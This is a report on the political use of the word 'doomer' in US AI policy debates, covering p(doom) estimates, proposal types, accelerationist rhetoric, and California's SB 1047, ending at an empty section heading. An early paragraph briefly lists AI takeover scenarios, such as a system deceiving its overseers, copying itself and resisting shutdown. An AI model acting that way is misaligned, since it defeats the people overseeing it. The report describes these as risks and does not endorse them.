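# The word "doomer" as a political attack in United States AI policy

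## Who is called a doomer, and what they propose

"Doomer" is a usually hostile name for someone who thinks artificial intelligence may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The word came from internet slang. Federal officials were using it by 2025, and by the 2026 midterm elections it was a regular term of attack in American arguments over AI law, including arguments over bills that would let AI development continue under rules about testing, reporting or liability. People dispute whether the word makes those behind such bills look as if they want AI banned, and whether it has helped to defeat the bills. The word conflates how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is with what that person wants the law to do about it, and judging either dispute requires keeping the two separate.

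Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) treats "doom" as a catch-all for several ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone might use AI to design a biological weapon or cripple essential infrastructure. An autonomous system might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. Or AI might begin to improve AI faster than people can follow, until nobody controls the result.

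### Three beliefs and one number

People can be called doomers merely for believing that extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify giving something up to prevent it. According to AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, many AI researchers, policy analysts and heads of AI companies hold this view. In 2023, hundreds of such people signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others called doomers think extinction is likely. AISafety.info's example is Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect humanity to fail to prevent it but think trying is still worthwhile. Some think extinction is nearly certain, such as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%.

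In arguments about climate change, a "doomer" is often someone who has given up. The word rarely has that meaning in AI debates, where even people who think catastrophe is very likely campaign to prevent it.

People in the field express these beliefs as a number, p(doom), which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines as a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term "existential" usually covers human extinction, the permanent loss of human control over the future, and the collapse of civilization. There is no standard method for estimating p(doom). AI has never caused such a catastrophe, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Each estimate depends on one person's guesses about how fast AI will advance, how hard it will be to control, and how well governments will cope.

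Estimates of AI risk are hard to compare because the same percentage can refer to different disasters, over different periods, with or without the assumption that somebody builds a superhuman system. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's number is higher, but it refers to a less specific outcome and has no deadline.

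Surveys help only a little. The largest, in 2023, went to 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the 1,321 answers to one version of its question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5%, but a minority of high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. The same paper reports a mean of 50.5% on an adapted question put to the audience of a Harvard event on the subject before anyone had spoken, which mostly reflects who attends such events. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, argues that the 2023 survey overstates the danger.

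*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yampolskiy's 99% estimate with the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, that the probability is effectively zero. In its survey, the experts who knew least about the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least worried. Not knowing these ideas may make people less worried, or people who are already worried may go and learn them. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show which explanation is right.

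Nobody has fixed the point on this scale at which someone counts as a doomer, and usage varies. The blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI extinguishes humanity at between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Alexander gave the higher figure in a post explaining why he was *not* as much of a doomer as others. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was an optimist and put her own estimate at about 15%, according to AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, a hostile account, opens its list of influential doomers with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which builds AI.

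If holding the mildest of these beliefs makes someone a doomer, the group is enormous and includes people no one would think to insult with the word. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* surveyed national-security leaders and found that 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or exceeded the most they would accept while continuing to push for US leadership in AI. "Catastrophe" is a broader term than extinction, so the 61% can't all be counted as doomers in the strict sense. Still, some kind of alarm about AI is common among people whose job is to weigh threats.

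### Seven kinds of proposal

People's proposals for dealing with AI vary at least as much as their fears about it. The proposals below run roughly from least to most restrictive.

1. Under a voluntary commitment, a company promises to do something and breaks no law if it stops. A developer might announce that it will let outside experts examine its models.
2. A reporting rule makes a company disclose specified facts to the government or the public, such as its safety plan or any serious accident involving a model.
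3. A mandatory testing rule makes a company check a model for specified dangers, for instance whether it would help an amateur produce a pathogen.
4. A liability rule makes a company pay for harm, so that a hospital could sue a developer whose model had shut down its computers.
5. Licensing forbids a company to build or release certain models without a permit, much as a drug maker needs approval before it sells a drug.
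6. A conditional pause stops development until the world meets stated conditions. Companies might have to stop training larger models until independent scientists agree on a way to control them.
7. A ban forbids a kind of AI outright, with no condition that would lift it, as a law against building any superhuman system would.

The order is not exact. Liability doesn't block any model in advance, but a company facing unlimited damages might hold back a model that would have passed every test. Licensing amounts to reporting if the licensing office approves everyone, and to a ban if it approves no one. The most important distinction for the argument over the word "doomer" is between rules that let development continue and rules that stop it. From here on, this report calls reporting, testing and liability moderate proposals, and calls people who want a conditional pause or a ban prohibition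 advocates. It classifies each licensing proposal by its terms.

This section groups the conditional pause with the ban, even though its supporters intend development to resume, because the conditions for resuming could be hard to meet. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with limits on the most capable models and how to end them, suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and the most promising remedies. It concedes that such a survey would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. A pause that ends when experts agree could last a very long time. Supporters can reply that this is a reason to start on the conditions now, but in the meantime a pause and a ban would have much the same effect on a company that wants to train its next model.

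Some proposals combine a pause with a ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation that would, as Common Dreams reported, pause AI development until guardrails exist and ban superintelligence completely. An opponent who said that Sanders wanted a ban was describing his bill accurately. Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to make a deliberate slowdown possible. The statement is easy to mistake for a call to pause, but it does not call for one. The public seems to understand this kind of distinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported from its September poll that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

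### Why the belief does not settle the proposal

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the estimates of three AI company heads, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, at about 10 to 25% and notes that all three kept building without slowing down. In September 2026 all three urged a slowdown. Amodei had given his 25% estimate a year earlier, and an observer could not have predicted from it which course he would take.

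Experts who fear an AI disaster often propose ordinary laws. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgments of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Its examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, though a financial loss of that size is far less severe than extinction. The remedies it names are regulation, liability, mandatory insurance, transparency and monitoring.

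Some people inside the AI safety movement worry that its proposals are too weak, which is the opposite of opponents' complaint. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized the company's safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer for *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) that many AI safety advocates risk being "too reticent" to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

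A person can also want strict limits on AI while dismissing the idea that it could cause human extinction. Opposition to data centers and support for banning AI in classrooms, for example, draw on worries about pollution, power bills, jobs and children.

People's beliefs about AI risk are related to what they propose. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 99% is unlikely to be content with an annual report to a state agency, and may back a reporting bill only because a legislature will pass nothing stronger. So it is not absurd for an opponent to suspect that a mild bill is a first step towards a ban. But this is a suspicion about a particular author, and a probability estimate is not enough evidence to support it.

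### The camps

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with few legal limits. Their online movement is called e/acc, short for effective accelerationism. In TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, the anthropologist Spencer Kaplan says its adherents believe even human extinction would be acceptable if intelligence itself advanced. Kaplan is an outsider describing the movement at its most extreme, and people who oppose an AI bill are not necessarily accelerationists. *AI Risks* (2023), an early outline of the factions, lists the pursuit of business revenue as a separate motive.

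AI safety groups work on the danger that AI escapes human control or causes mass harm. They include research organizations such as Palisade Research and campaign groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that some of these groups want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, while others mainly want the public to see that time may be short.

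Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many came to think that the way to do that was to prevent an AI catastrophe. Their ideas and the AI safety movement's funding have been linked for years. Opponents often point out that two of the movement's largest donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic.

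Prohibition advocates and the safety groups overlap but are not identical. Sanders is a politician with many other complaints about the industry. He, Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader and Glenn Beck all supported the Future of Life Institute's recent declaration of AI policy priorities, but these allies don't necessarily share the movement's worst fears. Signing the declaration didn't make any of them a prohibition advocate either, since its priorities included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable.

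Critics of AI's present harms focus on discrimination, surveillance, labor and military use, and tend to regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls existential risk a convenient subject for executives who would rather not discuss the damage their products already do. Merve Hickok, who heads the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy, complains instead that money flowing to the opposing camps has polarized the field and left civil rights short of attention. These critics can be as scornful of doomers as venture capitalists are, but they want more regulation of AI.

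### What counts as a use of the word

Much of the evidence in later chapters consists of insults, so this report counts only "doomer" and its direct relatives, such as "doomers" and "doomerism", as uses of the word. David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, used it when he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' poor opinion of AI. "Panic", "cult", "fear-mongering" and similar terms are related charges, as is Lennard's "doomsaying", though it sounds close. "Doom" alone does not count, because the people under attack often use it themselves.

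Direct quotations are the strongest evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, had labeled the AI safety community "doomers". The report is good evidence that the groups used the word, but it does not show which bill or candidate they had in mind each time.

Some uses are descriptive. In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the journalist Garrison Lovely introduced his MIT Technology Review piece, which opens with the remark that it was a weird time to be an AI doomer and then explains what such people believe. The Atlantic published Wong's (2025) *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* under a subheading that described their warnings as harder to dismiss. A fair test of whether a use is descriptive is to replace "doomer" with its plain definition, "someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe", and see whether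 the point stays the same. Lovely's remark passes this test, but Sacks's phrase fails because it alleges an organized interest.

The test can miss a hostile use. After a Molotov cocktail hit Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The definition fits in that sentence, but the use is still hostile because it blames a whole group for one person's crime. It did have some factual basis, since the alleged attacker apparently had an account that had posted about Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

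The target of an attack matters as much as its tone. A lobbyist who says that a bill's three-day deadline for reporting accidents is too short for a small company is attacking the text, which anyone can open and check. A lobbyist who says that the sponsor is a doomer, or takes doomers' money, is attacking the author. Calling the proposal "a doomer bill" without naming a clause also counts as an attack on the author, because the claim can't be checked against the text. Merging means presenting the author of a moderate proposal as someone who advocates prohibition or acts for someone who does. Calling a legislator a doomer counts as merging only if the speaker also links the legislator to a ban.

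Accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to burden its rivals, can concern both a rule's effect and its sponsor's intent. The super PACs say that the safety movement promotes regulation that would favor Anthropic. Whether a given rule would do so depends on which companies its text covers and what compliance would cost each of them. Whether its sponsor intended that effect has to be established separately.

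## From internet slang to venture-capital essays, to the end of 2023

The word "doomer" came out of internet forums about peak oil, the point after which world oil production can only fall. Many members expected society to collapse soon afterwards and made plans for it. The Globe and Mail was calling them doomers by 2008, and some used the name for themselves. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, used his website to recommend eating less meat, preparing the house for a collapse and thinking twice about having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger, told fellow doomers to keep a positive attitude.

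The later doomer meme showed a man with no plans. According to Know Your Meme, it began on September 16, 2018, when an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a drawing of a depressed, alcoholic 23-year-old with no hope of a better job. The drawing belonged to a family of cartoons, with names modeled on "boomer", that users drew to mock different types of people. The word then reached a wider public through arguments about climate change, especially after the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker in 2019 that catastrophe was no longer avoidable. The climate scientist Michael Mann complained that such "doomist" writing led to the same inaction as denying climate change. Opponents of AI doomers later complained of nearly the opposite, that frightened people were pushing governments to do too much.

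### The first uses about AI

Some of the earliest datable uses of the word about AI come from people who were themselves worried about it. In a post dated April Fools' Day 2022, on a forum long used by people concerned about AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. A commenter replied that this attitude would push people towards "ineffective doomerism". The commenter meant despair, as the climate writers did, and wanted people to keep trying. Earlier uses may well exist in old social media posts.

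Within a year accelerationists were using the word against anyone who dwelt on the dangers. On March 11, 2023, the podcast Moment of Zen released *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, an episode with two founders of e/acc as guests. It titled one segment "Doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost of upside", meaning that people who count only what AI might destroy forget what they lose by not having it. The hostile use therefore predates the famous open letter published later that month, though the letter gave accelerationists many more people to apply the word to.

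### Doomers and decels

The e/acc movement was then less than a year old. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022, to a mix of approval and bafflement. In July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out what they called a physics-first view of its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

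The founders defined themselves against effective altruists from the start. In a live conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos said that effective altruism was popular and that they had picked a name to troll it. Elsewhere in the conversation, a speaker scorns those who would destroy the "techno-capital machine" and hand control to a few "hall monitors". Andreessen used "hall monitors" in an essay that June and "techno-capital machine", which he credited to the philosopher Nick Land, in another that October.

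The movement's other insult was "decel", short for decelerationist. In a December 2023 New York Times article that Low (2023) reposted, Kevin Roose wrote that members had bonded over shared scorn for "decels" and "doomers", whom he described as people who worry about the safety of AI, or regulators who want to slow it down. "Doomer" refers to a belief about the future and "decel" to a demand about the law, but pairing the words suggests that the belief and the demand go together. An official who thinks extinction very unlikely but wants companies to report accidents is neither a doomer nor, strictly, a decel, yet e/acc members could easily call that official both.

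### Three public warnings

Between March and May 2023, people worried about AI issued three warnings that differed greatly in what they asked for.

The Future of Life Institute published the first, an open letter, in March. Its signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* quotes their reason, that laboratories were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build minds that nobody could control. The Decoder named Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among the signatories. Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation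 on Advanced AI* (2023) put the total at more than 30,000 by September.

Was this a call for a ban? The organizers denied it. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) explains that the pause would leave most AI research alone, along with every product already on the market. The letter also contained moderate proposals, and Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* lists independent audits and the tracking of powerful systems among them. Still, its main request was to stop building the most capable models, with a minimum period and no maximum. An opponent could fairly say that the signatories wanted to halt frontier development for a while. "They want to ban AI" was false. (The institute did later ask for a moratorium on superintelligence, in a letter that AI Safety Newsletter says drew over 50,000 signatures.)

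Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little and did not sign it. In TIME on March 29, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that states should shut down large computing clusters, track sales of the chips they use, and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such runs. He was describing force used by states to uphold an international agreement, as they might against a secret weapons program, and was not inviting individuals to attack anyone. He was still a prohibition advocate by any definition, and critics of AI regulation quoted the airstrike passage for years.

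The third warning, on May 30, was the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hosted it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, also signed. The statement named no law, pause or agency, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

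The groups overlapped, since Bengio and Russell signed both the March letter and the May statement. But signing only the statement did not mean endorsing anything Yudkowsky proposed in TIME. Opponents found "doomer" useful partly because it covered everyone involved, from Yudkowsky to the head of OpenAI.

Hostile writers soon used it that way. Techdirt applied it to the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critic Tristan Harris, who had warned that AI could "eat the whole human culture", and joked that doomers conveniently needed no evidence. *AI doomers will doom us* starts from the airstrike proposal and argues that, to stop anyone secretly making chips, the state would have to monitor industry and consumption everywhere and look for unusual electricity use. This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky, because a worldwide halt does need some way of finding the people who break it.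 But the essay then calls a police state the path that "the AI doomers" want, as though they had all asked for his halt.

### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies. A week after the extinction statement, on June 6, he published an essay of almost 7,000 words on the firm's website. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). The Free Press, an opinion outlet, also ran the essay (Andreessen, *AI Will Save the World*).

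Andreessen uses "doomer" or "doomers" seven times in the text at a16z, and "doomerism" once. The first "doomer risk" is that AI will kill everybody. But he also applies the word to people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and to "automation-kills-jobs doomers", who expect mass unemployment. A person could therefore be called a doomer without having any view about extinction. The next day, Fortune (2023) used this wider sense, giving the fear of hate speech and misinformation as an example of the "doomer" myths that Andreessen had attacked.

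In his political argument, Andreessen borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers had both gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, because the laws upheld the Baptists' principle and brought the bootleggers customers. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen uses national Prohibition as his example and applies the idea to AI as follows.

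1. New technologies regularly set off moral panics. A panic may contain a legitimate concern, but it inflates the concern until people can no longer deal with it sensibly.
2. Various people are now using the panic about AI to demand restrictions and laws.
3. Some of them are "Baptists", who sincerely believe that AI threatens human existence. Others are "bootleggers", chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and free, open-source models.
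4. Some apparent Baptists are bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI.
5. The bootleggers win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the big banks. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the banks shaped it to suit themselves, and they are now much larger.
6. So even if the Baptists are sincere, and even if they are right, AI regulation will end up serving the big AI companies.

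The last step is a claim about regulatory capture, and it deserves an answer regardless of its tone. Large companies can afford compliance departments, and small ones often can't. In May 2023 Sam Altman had told a Senate committee that he favored licensing for the most powerful models, the kind of rule most likely to keep rivals out. But Andreessen's argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. Dodd-Frank is only one case, and banks can grow for many reasons. The largest developers would have little reason to lobby for a liability rule that falls mostly on them. The essay also never examines the thresholds or costs of any particular AI rule.

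The fourth step is the weakest. If a salary makes an expert's warning suspect, an investment in AI makes an investor's reassurance suspect too, and Andreessen's firm had many such investments. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay line by line, followed the link Andreessen gave as evidence that universities pay people to attack AI. It led to a Stanford report, written by people already on the university's staff, that found many benefits as well as some causes for concern.

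Andreessen next questions the believers' motives. He suggests that some people who build AI exaggerate its danger to magnify their own importance, and he says that safety researchers and ethicists "are paid to be doomers". He also says that "AI risk" has become a cult, and that cults are nothing unusual in California. To support the comparison, he takes Wikipedia's description of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform the world, and inserts AI into it in square brackets. The group of believers becomes "AI risk doomers", and the dramatic events that they think can change the world become AI bans, airstrikes on data centers and nuclear strikes. Silicon Republic combined the two insults in its headline, *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults*.

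Followers of a cult can be right about something, so the comparison doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. Andreessen makes a better point when he says that the believers offer no testable hypothesis and can't say how anybody would know the danger was getting close. He also argues that AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and will no more develop a wish to kill people than a toaster will. People who fear AI would answer that a system need not be alive, or want anything in the human sense, because it could do great harm while competently pursuing a goal.

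The essay also contains an early case of merging. Andreessen writes that the "true believers" are arguing for restrictions that range from "a ban on AI development" to airstrikes and nuclear war. The ban, the mildest restriction in that range, appears to be the six-month pause, since the links in that part of the essay include a New York Times report on the March letter and Yudkowsky's article. Jacobs noticed the same thing, writing that Andreessen presents Yudkowsky's extreme position as the critics' position even though Yudkowsky is "scarcely a typical critic of AI".

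This continues even where Andreessen agrees about a risk. He accepts that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI to do harm, and that governments should try to prevent it. His remedies are existing criminal laws and the use of AI for defense. He argues against the alternative of banning AI, which he thinks would require a totalitarian world government. He does not discuss requiring developers to test whether their models help people build biological weapons, a rule that would fall between his remedies and a ban.

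### "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on October 16, Andreessen (2023) declares a belief in accelerationism and puts the e/acc accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord first on his list of "patron saints". He lists "deceleration" among the enemies but does not use the words "doomer" or "decel".

Andreessen attacks a broader set of targets in the manifesto than in his June essay. He claims that a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and life for sixty years under a series of names. His list of those names begins with "existential risk" and includes "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". He says that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but the list covers both a company's risk manager and a campaigner for a worldwide ban. The manifesto therefore blurs moderate and extreme positions at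 least as much as the June essay did, although a search for the word "doomer" would not find it.

The best-known claim in Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. He argues that AI can save lives by improving medicine and by preventing car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and that letting people die by blocking the AI that would have saved them "is a form of murder".

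The first part is reasonable. If a drug that saves 10,000 people a year arrives a year late, about 10,000 people die who might have lived, and supporters of a pause have to count those deaths. But about eight billion people are alive, so a delay that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of them on average. Andreessen can leave this out only because he thinks the chance of extinction is zero, which is the view behind his toaster comparison. Molly White, who criticizes both camps in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, reads him as calling people who want guardrails no better than murderers. That goes a little beyond the text, since by his reasoning a guardrail that delayed nothing would cause no deaths. But the manifesto never mentions that such guardrails might be possible, and most bills on testing and reporting depend on that possibility.

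### Scientists and critics of present harms

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the most prominent researcher on the skeptics' side. He used "doomer" on social media, but his best-known attacks of 2023 relied on related accusations. In May he wrote that AI researchers mostly responded to "these prophecies of doom" by face-palming. In October he told Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, that Tegmark's "fear-mongering campaigns" would leave a few companies in control of AI. He accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. He also said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research, though he did not say that the three scientists wanted such a ban themselves. His argument was the same as Andreessen's, except that LeCun named people and did not describe them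 as a cult.

Critics of AI's present harms had begun using the vocabulary before Andreessen's essay. On June 2 The Atlantic published Matteo Wong's "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", which argued that technology companies' talk of apocalypse drew attention away from damage they were already doing. Timnit Gebru, a researcher who often criticizes the industry, had called accelerationists "absolutely bonkers" in 2022, but she also objected to warnings of runaway AI from people who had invested billions in the companies building it. Andreessen's June essay nonetheless cast many people who shared her concerns as doomers. Disconnect, a technology critic's newsletter, treated the essay as a sales pitch from an investor who needed a new story after crypto collapsed. Critics were still using the word in 2024, when Salon placed Jaan Tallinn in the "doomer" camp and pointed out that he had led a $124 million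 investment round for Anthropic.

### The reporting duty in Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. One part used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, to impose reporting requirements on companies that were training the largest models or planned to. These companies had to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and who held its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous behavior out of a model.

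Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, several times what outsiders estimated for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. A company had to disclose alarming test results, but the duty did not stop it from releasing the model.

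Opponents mostly described the order as red tape. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, called it a red-tape wish list that would keep new companies out of the market. Andreessen, LeCun and others signed a letter to Biden objecting to the definition of the models covered, which they thought was broad enough to catch small companies and open-source developers. Donald Trump, then campaigning to return to the White House, promised in December to cancel the order, which he linked to the censorship of Americans. None of these objections depended on calling anyone a doomer, though Andreessen had used the word freely in June.

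In December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department was to collect the reports, told a defense conference that the "move fast and break things" attitude she associated with effective acceleration was too dangerous for AI.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On November 17 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it but giving few details. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he had his job back. Two of the directors who removed him had links to effective altruism, and many journalists explained the affair as a battle between people who feared AI and people who wanted to develop it faster.

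The Economist called the sides "doomers" and "boomers". It defined doomers as people who believed that AI threatened human existence and therefore wanted stricter regulation. The magazine used the word descriptively, not mockingly, but its definition still tied belief in the threat to support for regulation. Doctorow (2023) was harsher on both sides in *The real AI fight*, which he tagged "doomers". He argued that accelerationists and effective altruists vigorously agreed about "something genuinely stupid".

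The explanation fitted the facts poorly. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the crisis, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, in March 2024, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. But anyone who learned the word "doomer" from that week's news learned it as the name of the side that had tried to oust Altman and lost.

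### The dispute over whether to use the word

Also in 2023, people on the forum where Yudkowsky had published his April post argued about whether to stop saying "doomer". The opening post objected to the word on three grounds. It turns an opinion, which a person might soon revise, into an identity and a tribe. Outsiders had chosen it, often as an insult. And people disagreed about what it meant. The poster had thought it meant someone who puts the chance of doom above about 80%, but heard several other definitions after asking around at a party. The post suggested saying "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned" instead, or just stating the belief.

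Some commenters did not see "doomer" as an insult to avoid. One reported that people at Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, used the word among themselves as a neutral name for a real cluster of views. Another objected that "AI pessimist" would include Gebru, who is very pessimistic about AI but scathing about the doomers.

A critic of the movement replied that it needed a name because people were spending tens of millions of dollars a year to promote "a very significant political program", and others were going to talk about it. The movement had once called itself the AI safety community, but Yudkowsky had declared that the phrase now belonged to other people and proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which hardly anyone adopted. Critics were told that "AI safety" was inaccurate and that "doomer" was rude. The critic wrote that he would rather be rude than inaccurate,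 and he promised to switch as soon as the movement agreed on another name.

He was right that an organized campaign should expect its opponents to call it something, and the movement had made the problem worse by abandoning its own label. But "doomer" is an odd name for a political program, because it refers to a forecast. The people called doomers in 2023 had variously asked for a worldwide shutdown, a six-month pause, audits, or no particular law. "Pause advocate" would have identified the program the critic opposed and excluded everyone who had signed only the May statement.

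## California's testing and liability bill, SB 1047, in 2024

Until 2024, the dispute over doomers was mostly about letters and essays. On February 7 of that year, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who has since won a seat in Congress, introduced Senate Bill 1047. Opponents could now argue about the provisions of a bill as well as about people. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers, and would have let the state sue careless developers.

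Three organizations sponsored the bill and supplied much of its detail, according to Scott Alexander, a supporter of the bill who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that hosted the 2023 extinction statement. Encode Justice is a youth group that campaigns about AI. Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit that Alexander joked "isn't part of our conspiracy", wanted a public computing cluster for researchers, which the bill called CalCompute.

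### What the bill required

The table compares the bill as Wiener introduced it (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024) with the text both houses passed in August (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. A derivative is, roughly, a copy of a covered model, modified or unmodified.

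| | February 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 calculations in training, or similar performance; no minimum cost | More than 10^26 calculations costing over $100 million; or a covered model after fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 calculations costing over $10 million |
| Before training | Certify, under penalty of perjury, that the model will lack hazardous capabilities, or else adopt safeguards and a safety plan | Adopt a safety plan that includes tests, and publish it with redactions |
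| Standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop the model and all its copies and derivatives | Be able to stop training, and any model or derivative the developer controls |
| Audits | By third parties "as appropriate" | Every year from 2026, by an independent auditor |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours to a new Frontier Model Division | Report within 72 hours to the Attorney General |
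| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report violations | The same, plus protection for reporting a serious danger that breaks no law |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, then 30% for later violations | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% |

The final bill covered "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a crime that a model committed with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not. The bill required developers to assess a model for these dangers before release and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.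 It prohibited them from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

The Attorney General could sue for penalties, damages and court orders. Penalties for a developer's safety failures required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Employees could ask a court to stop retaliation against them. The bill gave other people no new right to sue but preserved their existing rights.

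SB 1047 was a moderate proposal because companies could keep developing AI without asking anyone's permission, but it was still strict. The February version barred developers from even starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The final text dropped that clause and restricted only use and release. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection denied in its official analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), that the bill created a licensing regime or banned models above a certain size. The committee said the threshold was then about ten times the computing power used for any existing model.

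### Objections to the text

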